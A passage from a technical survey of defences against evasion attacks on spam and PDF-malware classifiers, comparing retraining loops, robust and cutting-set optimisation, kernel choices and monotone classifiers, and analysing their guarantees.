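Yet Brückner and Scheffer's spam experiments used binary word features, so the theorem did not strictly apply, and the method still beat ordinary SVMs on later email. A method may therefore be useful without the conditions its guarantee requires. But without the guarantee, a defender has much less reason to prefer a direct method to retraining, since the evidence for both is then experimental. Training was also considerably slower than for an ordinary SVM, and as the number of training emails rose from 50 to 3,200, this gap widened while the gain in accuracy shrank.

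### SMA, an exact method for binary features

Li and Vorobeychik's direct method, SMA (Stackelberg game multi-adversary model), keeps the features binary and lets each attacker have an objective other than hurting the defender. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014) presented a first version, which covered one of SMA's two attacker models. SMA requires a linear score and a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. For an attacker with a budget, it works as follows.

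1. Write the two-level problem. Each malicious training example *x<sub>i</sub>* is a separate attacker, who makes the cheapest successful change within the budget, or none at all. The defender chooses the weights that minimise the hinge loss after all attackers have responded, plus the penalty.

2. Replace the attackers' optimisation with constraints. List the possible attacks *x<sub>a</sub>*. A variable *z<sub>ia</sub>* is 1 if attacker *i* picks attack *a* and 0 otherwise, and each attacker picks exactly one. A variable *r<sub>a</sub>* is 1 if attack *a* evades the classifier and 0 if it doesn't. For each attacker *i* and each attack *a′* on the list, require

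$$\sum_a z_{ia}\,c(x_a,x_i)\;\le\;c(x_{a'},x_i)+M(1-r_{a'}),$$

where *M* is a very large number. If *a′* evades, the last term vanishes and the attacker's choice can't cost more than *a′*. If *a′* fails, the large number makes the constraint irrelevant.

3. Remove the products. The score after an attack contains terms such as *zw<sub>j</sub>*, which multiply two unknowns. A new variable *m* takes the place of each product, with the constraints

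$$-Mz\le m\le Mz,\qquad w_j-M(1-z)\le m\le w_j+M(1-z).$$

When *z* is 0, the first pair forces *m* to be 0. When *z* is 1, the second pair forces *m* to equal *w<sub>j</sub>*. After similar steps for the hinge loss and the penalty, the whole problem is a mixed-integer linear program, meaning that everything is linear but some variables must be 0 or 1. Existing solvers can find the best solution to such a program and prove that no other is better, although this may take a very long time.

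4. Cluster the attackers. The program needs a set of constraints for every attacker, so Li and Vorobeychik group the malicious examples into 100 clusters and use the mean of each as a representative attacker.

5. Generate the constraints as needed. Listing all 2<sup>*n*</sup> attacks is out of the question, so SMA starts with a few random ones. It solves the program, computes each representative attacker's best response to the resulting classifier, adds these attacks to the list and solves again. It stops when the list no longer changes.

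The last step looks much like the retraining loop, but the two methods treat old attacks differently. RAD keeps every attack as a malicious training example that the classifier should catch. In SMA, an attack on the list affects the loss only if an attacker would choose it against the classifier under consideration.

Two steps of SMA are approximations, although Li and Vorobeychik call it exact. The mean of a cluster of binary vectors usually contains fractions, so a representative attacker may start from an email in which a word has the value 0.3 instead of 0 or 1. More seriously, SMA often finds the attackers' responses by approximate search. For attackers with a budget, it uses a variant of an algorithm by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek. For linear classifiers with binary features and a cost that adds up over the features, the original algorithm guarantees an attack that costs at most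 twice the minimum. If the minimum is 3 and the budget is 5, such a search could return an attack that costs 6, and SMA would wrongly treat the attacker as giving up. For Li and Vorobeychik's other attacker model, SMA uses coordinate greedy, the same local search as RAD. The solver's proof of optimality covers only the attacks on the list, so in these cases SMA can still overlook an attack, which is the weakness that a direct method was supposed to remove.

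### The reply from scale

Li and colleagues compared RAD and SMA on Enron email with 30 binary features, using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They varied how willing the attacker was to change features. RAD scored nearly as well as SMA, particularly when the attacker was not too willing to make changes, and an ordinary SVM was much more vulnerable. RAD also ran far faster. They put SMA's limit at 10 to 30 features, but ran RAD with 2,000 in other Enron tests.

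This is a strong argument against SMA. A spam filter that can use only 30 words has little practical value, and even at that size SMA gained little despite taking more computation. But nobody could run SMA on 2,000 features, so the comparison doesn't show how far RAD falls short of the best possible classifier at that size. The shortfall may well grow with the number of features, because the search has more places to get stuck.

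It is a weaker argument against robust optimisation in general. SMA is slow because it uses 0/1 variables to work out which attack each attacker would prefer. A defender who assumes the worst case doesn't need these variables, and the formula for linear classifiers works with thousands of features as easily as with 30. The drawback is that the min-max problem is pessimistic.

Li and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings*, tried to reduce the computation another way. They use learning only to infer attackers' preferences, and then optimise a separate, possibly randomised rule for what to do with each input. This gives a linear program that is again too large to write out. They shrink it by describing the rule more compactly and adding constraints only as attackers' best responses make them necessary. The resulting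 decisions are near-optimal.

### Cutting-set methods

Adding attacks as needed is a general technique. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, describe it for problems in which a constraint must hold for every value of some uncertain quantity. A pessimizing oracle is a procedure that returns the worst value for a given solution. To train a classifier this way, the defender gives each malicious example a loss variable *ξ<sub>i</sub>*, which must be at least as large as the loss on every allowed attack:

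$$\xi_i\;\ge\;\ell(f_w(x'),+1)\quad\text{for every }x'\text{ with }c(x',x_i)\le B.$$

The method starts with only the original examples. It finds the best classifier for the current list of constraints, uses the oracle to find the worst attack on each malicious example, and adds the attacks that violate a constraint. It repeats these steps until the largest violation is below a chosen tolerance.

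The cutting-set method again differs from RAD in how its objective treats old attacks. If one malicious file has three stored attacks with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, RAD adds all three to the training loss, for a total of 1.5. The cutting-set method counts only the largest, 0.8, as the min-max problem requires.

With an exact oracle, the defender can also bound how far the current classifier is from the best possible. The lowest possible worst-case loss is at least the lowest loss for a partial list of attacks, because that problem is easier than the full one, and at most the current classifier's worst-case loss. If these bounds are 41 and 43, the current classifier's worst-case loss is within 2 of the lowest possible, and the defender can decide whether another round is worthwhile.

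Mutapcic and Boyd prove that the method stops. Each new constraint rules out the current solution and a small region around it, and only a limited number of such regions fit into a bounded space. If *R* is the radius of a ball containing all the candidate solutions, *G* the fastest rate at which a constraint can change with the solution, and *V* the tolerance, the number of rounds is at most

$$\left(\frac{RG}{V}+1\right)^n,$$

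where *n* is the number of parameters to choose. This is useless as a forecast: with 30 parameters and *RG/V* = 100, it allows about 10<sup>60</sup> rounds. In practice, Mutapcic and Boyd typically needed about ten. One of their examples was an array of 40 antennas whose positions are slightly uncertain. The method converged in 20 rounds and had a very good design after 10.

The antennas also show that a robust design can perform worse when there are no errors. The array should reject signals from unwanted directions, so lower gain there is better. The design that ignored position errors had a gain of 0.0026 when every antenna was exactly in place, but it was extremely sensitive to errors. The robust design had a gain of 0.205 with perfect positions and 0.212 in the worst case.

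The method needs the objective and constraints to be convex only in the parameters, so that each round's training problem is tractable. They can depend on the attacker's change in any way, as long as the oracle is exact, and the convergence proof doesn't use convexity at all. Kernel SVMs meet the convexity requirement. Their score is nonlinear in the input but linear in the weights, so the hinge loss is convex in the weights for any fixed list of attacks.

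The oracle is the harder part. Mutapcic and Boyd list several cases with exact oracles, including linear functions over an ellipsoid, functions that only rise or only fall in each variable over a box, and sets small enough to check one by one. An RBF score is a sum of peaks and dips, so it generally fits only the last case. For Hidost, the PDF detector with 961 binary features, an attacker who may flip two features has 461,280 pairs to choose from, few enough for a computer to check. With three flips, there are about 147 million combinations to check for each malicious file in each round.

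An approximate oracle may underestimate the worst violation, so the method may stop too early. Mutapcic and Boyd say they then can't even be sure that the final solution satisfies the constraints. They still report good results with approximate oracles, and advise running the oracle at maximum effort before accepting a solution. If an approximate oracle is acceptable, even EvadeML could act as the oracle, because a cutting-set method only needs a program that returns attacks. But the defender would lose the guarantee, and with it most of the advantage over retraining.

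Later work has reduced the computation required and extended the range of problems that can be solved. *Online First-Order Framework for Robust Convex Optimization* (2016) notes that solving a full optimisation problem in every round can take a prohibitive amount of computation, and instead uses gradient-type steps that take little. *An exact approach for a class of robust nonlinear optimization problems* (2024) combines cutting sets with branch and bound, a search that splits a problem into parts and discards those that can't contain the best solution. It handles constraints made of sums of products, each a linear function times a concave function of the uncertain quantity. The Gaussian functions in an RBF kernel are not concave, so an RBF score does not have this form as it stands.

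### What direct methods require

The requirements differ from method to method:

- A stated attack set or attacker objective. Most methods need it as formulas. Cutting-set methods can use a program that returns attacks.
- An exact way to find the worst attack, or a proven limit on the damage it can do. Linear scores with norm budgets have a formula, and some methods for tree ensembles and neural networks use limits instead.
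- A training loss that is convex in the parameters, if the defender wants the best classifier and not just a local optimum.
- For Stackelberg prediction games, unrestricted movement in the space where the classifier is linear, a convex and smooth attacker loss, and a squared-distance cost.
- For SMA, a linear score, a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, an attacker whose choices fit into linear constraints, and no more than a few dozen features.
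- Control over the training objective. A defender who can only call an existing training program can't use most of these methods.

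## The case for changing the kernel or the features instead

Retraining and robust optimisation both require the defender to model the attacker during training, which takes extra computation. The alternative is to choose a classifier that is hard to evade and train it in the ordinary way. In *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks*, Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016) aim to build kernel machines that resist evasion and need no more computation than ordinary ones. They adjust the penalty on the weights, the kernel and its parameters, and the relative cost of errors on each class.

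### Matching the penalty to the attack

For linear classifiers, the argument follows from the dual norms in the previous section. If the attacker changes a few features a lot (a sparse attack), the matching defence is penalising the largest absolute weight, which spreads the weight evenly over the features. A dense attack, which changes every feature a little, calls for penalising the length of the weight vector, as an ordinary SVM already does.

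Russu (2017), in *Secure Machine Learning Against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, illustrates this with a handwritten 9 that the attacker wants classified as an 8. After a sparse attack, the ordinary SVM missed the image, scoring it −0.19, while the SVM with even weights caught it with a score of 1.1. After a dense attack, the ordinary SVM caught the image with a score of 0.24, while the SVM with even weights missed it, scoring it −0.84. The defender therefore has to predict the kind of attack, and a wrong guess can make the classifier less secure than an ordinary SVM. In spam and PDF malware detection, where Russu argues that only sparse attacks make sense, the SVM with even weights was the most secure of the five linear classifiers tested.

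Evenly spread weights also require the detector to compute and store every feature. On the PDF data, a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights set 91% of them to zero but concentrated the remaining weight on a few features. Russu's compromise mixed the two penalties, which set 69% of the weights to zero and kept the detector reasonably secure.

### Choosing a kernel

Penalising the weights of a kernel SVM limits movement in kernel space, which doesn't correspond to the edits that attackers make. Russu therefore concentrates on the kernel and on how the detector treats files unlike anything in the training data. With an RBF kernel, such a file's similarity to each training file is close to 0, so its score is close to the constant *b*. If *b* is positive, such files are classified as malicious, and the attacker has to imitate benign ones. In the earlier one-feature example, with *b* = 0.1,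 an attacker who started at −0.5 and moved left never evaded detection. With *b* = −0.1, the same attacker would succeed after moving about 1.02.

Russu also recommends matching the kernel to the attack. The RBF kernel suits dense attacks, and the Laplacian kernel, which uses the total change over all features, suits sparse ones:

$$k(x,x_i)=\exp(-\gamma\,\|x-x_i\|_1).$$

Reducing *γ* should help too, because the score then changes more slowly as the attacker edits the file.

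This advice rests on a bound that has two errors. For the RBF kernel, it assumes that squared distances obey the triangle inequality, but the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the two steps through 1 add up to only 2. The bound also fails to allow for benign examples lowering the score more as the attacker gets closer to them. For the Laplacian kernel, a correct version is

$$f(x)-f(x')\;\le\;\big(1-e^{-\gamma\|x'-x\|_1}\big)\sum_i\alpha_i.$$

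A smaller *γ* limits the fall in the score if the weights *α* stay the same. But the attacker only has to bring the score below zero, and *γ* also affects the starting score. The next table varies *γ* in the one-feature example and keeps everything else fixed. The attacker starts at 0.5, and an honest file is at 2.4, near the benign training example at 3.

| *γ* | Attacker's starting score | Distance to the boundary | Label of the honest file |
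|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 1.21 | Benign |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.16 | Benign |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2.02 | Malicious |

Lowering *γ* to 0.1 barely helps, because the starting score falls along with the slope. Raising it to 10, against Russu's advice, makes evasion much harder but also makes the classifier flag the benign file.

For the many detectors that use binary features, the Laplacian and RBF kernels are the same function, because the total change and the squared distance both equal the number of features that differ. These detectors include three of the four PDF detectors that Tong and colleagues studied.

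Russu's kernel experiment used only Laplacian SVMs, so it doesn't test the advice about matching the kernel to the attack. It used 5,000 PDF files for training and another 5,000 for testing, with sparse attacks. Penalising errors differently for the two classes improved detection at a 1% false positive rate more than giving each class its own *γ* did.

To choose the parameters, Russu simulated attacks on part of the training set and kept the settings with the best trade-off between accuracy before and after the attacks. Russu concedes that this takes a lot of computation. Much of the computation has moved from training to tuning, and the result still depends on the quality of the attack program.

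### Kernel width and smoothness

Other research contradicts the advice to make the score smoother. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 study in which Yi Han and Benjamin Rubinstein used gradient descent to attack SVMs that had a Gaussian (RBF) kernel. They found that carefully reducing the kernel's smoothness made the SVMs much more robust.

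Yadav and colleagues' own tests mostly agree. They used the Matérn family of kernels, which ranges from a Laplacian kernel with a sharp peak at each training example to the smooth Gaussian. Their Laplacian kernel uses straight-line distance, unlike Russu's. They measured how three settings affected robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under attack:

- Smoothness: smoother kernels were less robust on three of four image collections, and there was no clear pattern on the fourth.
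- Width: narrower Laplacian kernels were generally more robust to strong attacks but could be less accurate without them. The effect of width was less regular with the Gaussian kernel.
- Ridge penalty, which penalises the size of the function in kernel space: a strong penalty helped against large changes on three of the four collections, at some cost in ordinary accuracy.

A narrow kernel can also stop a gradient attack without making evasion impossible. With *γ* = 10 in the example above, the slope halfway between the two training examples is about 10⁻⁸. Plain gradient descent effectively stops there, even if the attacker has enough budget to reach the boundary. Attacks with fixed-size steps avoid this problem, but they can still follow a slope in the wrong direction.

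### Kernel machines compared with neural networks

Yadav and colleagues compared kernel machines with neural networks on five image datasets and three tabular ones. The kernel machines were SVMs, kernel logistic regression (KLR), which replaces the hinge loss with a smooth one, and kernel ridge regression, which uses squared errors. The networks included LeNet, a small network designed for images, and the much larger WideResNet. Some versions of the smaller networks were adversarially trained on fresh attacks, as Goodfellow and colleagues did.

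For each type of model, they chose the version with the highest accuracy on unattacked validation images. The main attack, projected gradient descent, takes repeated steps that raise the loss and returns to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. They also ran a variant that adapts its step size, and recorded the lower of the two accuracies. In the results below, the attacker may change every pixel by up to the stated budget, where 8/255 means 8 of the 255 brightness steps between black and white.

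Results on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing images, support the case for kernels. Under attacks of size 8/255, a Laplacian SVM kept 69.1% accuracy and an ordinary LeNet kept 26.9%, although they scored almost the same without attacks (90.0% and 90.5%).

The most striking result is on KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, at a budget of 40/255. Gaussian KLR kept 73.4% accuracy without any training on attacks, compared with 28.0% for the adversarially trained LeNet and 16.2% for the Gaussian SVM, although the paper's detailed results give 3.9% for the SVM.

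However, the adversarially trained networks had prepared for changes of up to 16/255, and this attack was two and a half times as large. The comparison shows that their protection didn't extend that far, but it doesn't show how a network trained at 40/255 would have done. The kernel advantage also depends on the budget, as the KMNIST results for models without adversarial training show:

| Model | No attack | 8/255 | 20/255 | 40/255 |
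|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian KLR | 92.3% | 85.1% | 62.6% | 12.5% |
| Laplacian SVM | 90.5% | 82.9% | 60.4% | 11.4% |
| Gaussian SVM | 93.1% | 83.0% | 49.5% | 3.9% |
| LeNet | 95.5% | 87.3% | 57.6% | 4.1% |
| WideResNet | 98.6% | 95.0% | 30.7% | 0.1% |

At 8/255, both networks beat all three kernel machines. At 40/255, all five models fail on most images. Changing either the kernel or the loss of the kernel machine with 73.4% accuracy lowers its accuracy to 12.5% or less, so kernel machines in general are not this robust.

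Gaussian KLR is also less accurate without an attack. On FashionMNIST its accuracy was 87.0%, compared with 89.6% for the Gaussian SVM and 90.5% for LeNet, and Yadav and colleagues report a similar pattern on KMNIST. If attacks on a spam filter were rare, protection against them would not justify 3 more errors per 100 messages.

The advantage is weaker on harder images. Yadav and colleagues tested five pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Kernel machines beat fully connected networks on four of the pairs, by at most 4 percentage points. LeNet was about as robust as the kernel machines against perturbations limited in straight-line distance, and more robust against those limited in the change to each pixel.

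Letting the kernel learn which features matter can also reduce robustness. On photographs of house numbers, a recursive feature machine, which repeatedly reweights the features in the kernel, raised ordinary accuracy from 62.6% to 82.5%. But it lowered accuracy under adversarial perturbations of size 8/255 from 34.4% to 21.3%.

The three tabular datasets are closer to security data, and the attack on them had to respect constraints among the features. No model did best on all three. On phishing websites at the smallest attack budget, kernel ridge regression kept 31.1% accuracy, the neural network 42.0% and the recursive feature machine 63.5%. Kernel ridge regression did best on bank marketing data, and the network did best on census data at every budget.

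### Gradient masking

Some classifiers have gradients that mislead an attack program even though successful attacks exist nearby. This problem, called gradient masking, makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their main attacks, which other researchers had tuned against neural networks, may overstate the robustness of kernel machines. They think this is unlikely because kernel machines should give an attacker a smooth surface to follow.

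To check, they ran SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope by comparing the classifier's loss on pairs of nearby images, without using its gradient. SPSA should normally do less damage than a gradient attack, so if it does more, the gradients are probably misleading.

The Laplacian random-feature classifiers failed the check. They approximate a kernel machine by training a linear classifier on thousands of random waves. On KMNIST at 40/255, one of them kept 71.2% accuracy under the gradient attack but only 8.1% under SPSA. Yadav and colleagues attribute the gap to the distribution of the random frequencies, which includes some extremely high ones. The gradient probably follows the small ripples these create rather than the overall slope.

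The exact kernel machines passed the check wherever Yadav and colleagues report it, but SPSA isn't a demanding test. The Gaussian SVM on KMNIST kept 58.9% accuracy under SPSA at 40/255 but only 3.9% under the gradient attack, so SPSA could miss fairly serious masking. SPSA also follows the local slope, and in the one-feature example it would move left from −0.5, as gradient descent does. For Gaussian KLR, Yadav and colleagues report the check on FashionMNIST and QMNIST, a collection of digits, but not on KMNIST, where the model achieved 73.4%.

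A better test would train a substitute model, find inputs that evade it, and try those inputs on the real target. Biggio and Roli describe this approach for classifiers that are too complex to attack directly. An SVM with a wider kernel could serve as the substitute for one with a narrow kernel.

### Binary features and monotone classifiers

Robustness to slight changes in brightness is weak evidence of robustness for malware detectors with binary features, because those features can't change slightly. An attacker may also be able to change hundreds of them by adding harmless content. Suppose a malicious training file has 10 features that a certain benign file lacks, and the benign file has 200 that the malicious one lacks. If the attacker adds all 200, the new file differs from the benign file on only 10 features and from the malicious original on 200. An RBF kernel therefore gives it a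 higher similarity to the benign file for any *γ*. A classifier with a very narrow kernel might still reject it, but would also tend to reject other benign files that differ from this one on 10 features.

Designers can leave out the features that make imitation easy. In some of the PDF experiments, Russu kept only 100 features, chosen because they had higher values in malicious files. In 2015, Zhang and colleagues proposed adversarial feature selection, which chooses features for resistance to evasion as well as accuracy. This method, too, requires a model of the attack to estimate that resistance.

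Another option is to look for files that resemble neither class. Russu combined a random forest with an SVM trained only on benign files, and used a third classifier to merge their outputs. When Russu added the features of benign files to malicious ones, ordinary random forests missed many of the attacks, while the combination detected far more. But the simulated attacker kept adding benign content, which made the files look unusual. An attacker who knew about the SVM could add only as much as needed.

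Monotone classifiers offer a guarantee against additions. In a monotone classifier, raising any feature never lowers the malicious score, so the attacker's best addition is to add nothing:

$$\max_{x'\ge x}\ell(f(x'),+1)=\ell(f(x),+1),$$

where *x′* ≥ *x* means that no feature has decreased. The inner maximum of the min-max problem disappears, and the defender only has to train an ordinary classifier under the monotonicity constraint. A linear classifier satisfies the constraint if all its weights are non-negative, and tree ensembles can satisfy it too. Inigo Incer and colleagues applied the idea to malware detection in 2018. The guarantee holds for any number of additions and needs no attack program, but the defender has to give up the standard RBF SVM, whose benign examples lower the score of files that come to resemble them.

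The detector also can no longer treat the presence of any feature as evidence that an input is harmless. A spam filter can't trust a message more because it mentions a colleague's project, since a spammer could add the same words. The choice of features matters too. If "cheap" makes up 2 of the 100 words in an email, adding 100 harmless words cuts its relative frequency from 2% to 1%, so padding could still get the email past a monotone filter that uses relative frequencies. This can't happen if the filter uses word counts or the presence of words, because adding words doesn't reduce either.

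An attacker can still evade a monotone detector by removing features. A spammer who replaces "cheap" with "che4p" removes one feature and adds another that the filter may never have seen, so the score can fall. EvadeML's deletions and swaps cause the same problem in PDF files. To resist such attacks, the detector would have to recognise malicious files from features that the attacker can't remove without breaking the files.

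## When the retraining loop stops, what it then guarantees and what it costs

Monotone classifiers and linear classifiers trained by robust optimisation have a guarantee that covers every attack in a stated set. RAD, Li and colleagues' version of the retraining loop, has a guarantee for any kind of classifier, but it covers only the training files and the attacks that one particular oracle returns, and it holds only if the loop stops by itself. Reaching that point can take a lot of computation with a kernel SVM.

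### The bound and its proof

When the loop stops, the defender has a classifier with parameters *ŵ* and a list *N<sub>i</sub>* of stored attacks for each malicious training example *x<sub>i</sub>*. The final training loss adds up the losses on the original data and on everything in the lists:

$$L_N(w)=\sum_{i:\,y_i=-1}\ell(f_w(x_i),-1)+\sum_{i:\,y_i=+1}\;\sum_{x'\in N_i\cup\{x_i\}}\ell(f_w(x'),+1)+\lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

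Li and colleagues prove in three steps that this total is at least the lowest adversarial risk any classifier could achieve against the same oracle.

1. The loop has just run the oracle against *ŵ* on every malicious example and found nothing to add. Each answer *O(ŵ, x<sub>i</sub>)* is therefore either in *N<sub>i</sub>* already or is *x<sub>i</sub>* itself, because an attacker who can't evade the classifier keeps the original file.
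2. The training loss therefore includes the loss on every current attack. It also includes the losses on older attacks, which are never negative. Leaving those out gives the adversarial risk of *ŵ*, so the training loss is at least that large.
3. The adversarial risk of *ŵ* is at least the lowest adversarial risk of any classifier.

In symbols,

$$L_N(\hat w)\;\ge\;L_A(\hat w;O)\;\ge\;\min_w L_A(w;O).$$

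The proposition only establishes that some classifier has a low risk. The first inequality is more useful to a defender because it applies to the classifier the defender has. If that classifier's final training loss is 12, it makes at most 12 errors on the training files when attackers respond as the oracle does, because each error adds at least 1 to the hinge loss.

The loop can stop while some attacks still succeed, because it only checks whether the attacks are new. Suppose a spammer can give a message exactly the same features as three honest emails in the training data. RAD adds the message with the label malicious, but the three honest emails outweigh it, so the classifier still labels that combination of features benign. The oracle returns the same message in the next round, the list doesn't change, and the loop stops. The spam still gets through, even though the bound holds, because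 the training loss that forms the bound already includes the loss on that message.

### The conditions

The proof depends on several conditions, and real applications often break at least one of them.

- **The oracle matches the attacker.** The bound covers only what the oracle returns. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker who searches better than the oracle can do more damage than the bound allows.
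- **The oracle's answer is unique.** If two attacks are equally good for the attacker, the oracle may return the one already in the list while a real attacker uses the other, which the training loss doesn't include.
- **The defender never removes old attacks or reduces their weight.** Removing one may remove the current attack, and then step 1 fails. Averaging fails too. If a file has four stored attacks with losses of 0, 0, 0 and 0.8, their average is 0.2, but the attacker can cause a loss of 0.8. A defender who wants to restore the balance between the classes can count honest examples more than once instead. This only raises the training loss, so the inequality survives.
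- **The training algorithm finds the global minimum.** Li and colleagues state their result for every *w*, including classifiers that the loop never produced, and this requires *ŵ* to have the lowest possible training loss. SVM training is convex and meets the condition. Neural network training and greedy tree learning generally don't. The chain of inequalities above still holds for the classifier they return, but a better fit to the same data might exist, and attackers might have new ways to evade that one.
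- **The loop stops by itself.** If the defender stops it after a fixed number of rounds, the latest attacks may not be in the data.

The defender can also go wrong in choosing which attacks to add. An oracle for the min-max problem returns the most damaging change, even if the classifier still detects the result. Suppose this change lowers a file's score to 0.2, for a loss of 0.8, but the classifier still detects the file. A loop that adds only successful evasions would omit it and leave the 0.8 out of the total loss. The pseudocode of Li and colleagues avoids this by adding every new answer from the oracle, whether or not it evades detection.

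Tong and colleagues' loop on the PDF detector SL2013 stopped by itself after ten rounds, when the attack program EvadeML could no longer evade the detector starting from any of the 40 malicious files they used. In the resulting bound, the other 5,546 malicious training files count, at best, as files whose senders never adapt. Tong and colleagues thought it realistic that a large proportion of malicious files come from senders who don't adapt.

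### Charging for every attack instead of the worst one

Step 2 of the proof leaves out the losses on all the older attacks, which can make the bound very loose. Retraining sums the losses on all stored attacks, so ten attacks with a loss of 0.2 each add 2.0 to the training loss, compared with 0.2 in the min-max problem. The true adversarial risk may be lower still. A loss of 0.2 means a score of 0.8, so the classifier catches all ten attacks. If no other attack works, the attacker goes back to the original file, which may have a loss of 0.

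The extra losses also affect which classifier training selects. In a made-up example with one feature, three honest emails have the value 0, and one malicious email has ten stored attacks, all very close to 1. For simplicity, the score is *x* − *b*, so training chooses only the boundary *b*, between 0 and 1. Each honest email has a loss of 1 − *b*, and each attack has a loss of about *b*.

| Charge for the malicious email | Total loss | Best boundary | Label of a new honest email at 0.5 |
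|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over ten attacks | 3(1 − *b*) + 10*b* = 3 + 7*b* | 0 | Malicious |
| Worst attack only | 3(1 − *b*) + *b* = 3 − 2*b* | 1 | Benign |

With the boundary at 1, the attacks score about 0 and may evade the filter, so each choice has a drawback. A defender might reasonably prefer either one. But with retraining, how much this email counts depends on how many rounds happened to produce a new attack from it, not on the defender's preference.

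*Robust counterparts of inequalities containing sums of maxima of linear functions* (2015) notes that if a cutting-set method stops with a tolerance of zero, its solution is optimal. But RAD gives no lower bound, so the defender can't tell how far the classifier is from the best one. With a convex learner such as an SVM, the defender can get a lower bound for the min-max problem from one extra training run, which uses the same stored attacks but counts only the largest loss for each file. If RAD's final training loss is 60 and the extra run gives 41, the lowest possible worst-case loss is at least 41. It is also at most 60 if the oracle always finds the most damaging attack and the loop has added every such attack.

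The gap between the sum and the maximum disappears when the classifier has no loss on any stored attack. An RBF SVM with weak regularisation can get close to zero loss on any finite training set, as long as identical inputs never have different labels. But a classifier this flexible can still do badly on new files and attacks.

### New files

The bound covers attacks that start from training files, but a working detector has to handle attacks on files it has never seen. When the SL2013 loop stopped, EvadeML failed on all 40 training files but still succeeded on 4 of the 100 test files that Tong and colleagues had held out. This test gives the defender an estimate for new files, which the proposition does not provide. If the 100 files are a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the true evasion rate runs from about 1% to 10%. The estimate applies only to EvadeML with the same settings.

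Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, note that nobody had proved that training on attacks protects against future ones, even when the same program generates them. They study learners with a perfect attack oracle, which finds a successful attack whenever one exists and otherwise confirms that there is none. They prove that such a learner can succeed for every possible set of attacks only if the class of classifiers is online learnable. A class is online learnable if some algorithm makes at most a fixed number of mistakes on any sequence of examples, however long, that one classifier in the class labels entirely correctly.

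Even very simple classes fail this condition, such as the classifiers that label everything to the right of some point on a line as malicious. An opponent can always ask about the middle of the interval where that point may still lie, declare the learner's answer wrong, and continue with the half that remains, so there is no limit to the number of mistakes the learner can be forced to make.

With binary features there are finitely many classifiers, so the number of mistakes has a limit, but the limit may be too large to be useful. An RBF SVM with unrestricted weights can label the 2<sup>135</sup> possible inputs of PDFRate-B in any way, so its limit is 2<sup>135</sup> mistakes. These results show that even with a perfect oracle, a general guarantee about new files requires restricting the classifier. They describe the worst case over all attack sets and all distributions of files, so they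 don't show that retraining fails on PDF malware.

Montasser and colleagues also consider an imperfect attack program that doesn't change over time. For online learnable classes, they give an algorithm that keeps the error low on that program's future attacks. They describe their methods as considerably more sophisticated than ordinary adversarial training and perhaps not easy to implement yet.

### When the search misses attacks

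Li and colleagues extend their bound to coordinate greedy with random restarts. Suppose there are *m* malicious examples, and the search misses the best attack on each with probability *q*. With probability at least 1 − *p*, the lowest achievable adversarial risk, now counting each error as 1, is at most the final training loss plus

$$\delta=mq+\tfrac12\left(\ln\tfrac1p+\sqrt{\ln^2\tfrac1p+8mq\,\ln\tfrac1p}\right).$$

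The term *mq* is the expected number of misses, and the rest allows for more misses than expected. With 1,000 malicious examples, a 1% chance of missing each one and 95% confidence, the expected number of misses is 10 and ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0. The allowance is half the sum of 3.0 and 15.8, or 9.4, so the bound rises by 19.4 errors. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% limit of 15 misses, so the formula somewhat overestimates the limit.

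More restarts quickly reduce the number of errors added to the bound if each restart has a good chance of finding the attack. In the earlier example of a filter with two suspicious words, each restart found the attack half the time. For 1,000 such emails, five restarts would add 46.5 errors to the bound and ten would add 5.3.

However, the formula assumes that the search fails independently on each file. Spam and malware often come in families, and a search that misses an attack on one member may miss it on all the others. Suppose the 1,000 files form ten families of 100, and the search has a 1% chance of failing on each entire family. It still has a 1% chance of failing on any given file, but it has a 9.6% chance of failing on at least 100 files, so the claim of at most 19.4 additional errors with 95% confidence is false.

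The defender also has to estimate *q*, which requires knowing the best attack. The result of a much longer search can be used in its place, but that search may miss the same attacks as the short one. The estimate also has to apply to the final classifier. Retraining removes the attacks that the search finds easily, so the remaining attacks are probably harder for it to find, and a value of *q* measured on the original classifier may be too low.

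### Whether the loop stops

If the number of possible inputs is finite, the loop must eventually stop, because every round except the last adds at least one new attack to some file's list, and no list can be longer than the number of possible inputs. However, the limit this gives on the number of rounds is too high to be useful. With 1,000 malicious files and 30 binary features, it is about a trillion.

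With continuous features, the loop may never stop. In the earlier example on a line, with honest examples at 0 and 6 and a malicious one at 3, an attacker who could move up to 2.9 ran out of new attacks after eight additions. If the attacker can move up to 3, every attack lands halfway between an honest example and the previous attack on that side. Retraining then moves the boundary half the remaining distance towards the honest example, so there is always another point to attack.

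The loop doesn't stop here, because the attacker can get as close as desired to an honest example. If there is a gap, the loop stops, and the number of rounds grows slowly as the gap shrinks. The loop makes 16 additions with a budget of 2.99 and 22 with a budget of 2.999.

A similar argument applies to an RBF SVM in any number of dimensions. Suppose the SVM allows no training errors and has no constant term *b*. Suppose some classifier of this type gives every reachable malicious input a score of at least 1 and every honest training file a score of at most −1. Let *W* be the length of that classifier's weight vector in kernel space. The loop then adds attacks in at most *W*<sup>2</sup> rounds, for the following reasons.

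1. Training selects the shortest weight vector that gives all the stored examples scores of at least 1 or at most −1, as their labels require.
2. A successful attack has a score of 0 or less before retraining and at least 1 afterwards. Every input has length 1 in kernel space, so the weight vector must move by at least 1 to raise the score that much.
3. The old vector was the shortest one that met the old requirements, and the new vector also meets them. The set of vectors that do so is convex, so the squared length rises by at least the square of the movement, which is at least 1.
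4. The squared length can't exceed *W*<sup>2</sup>, because the classifier assumed at the start meets every requirement the loop could ever add.

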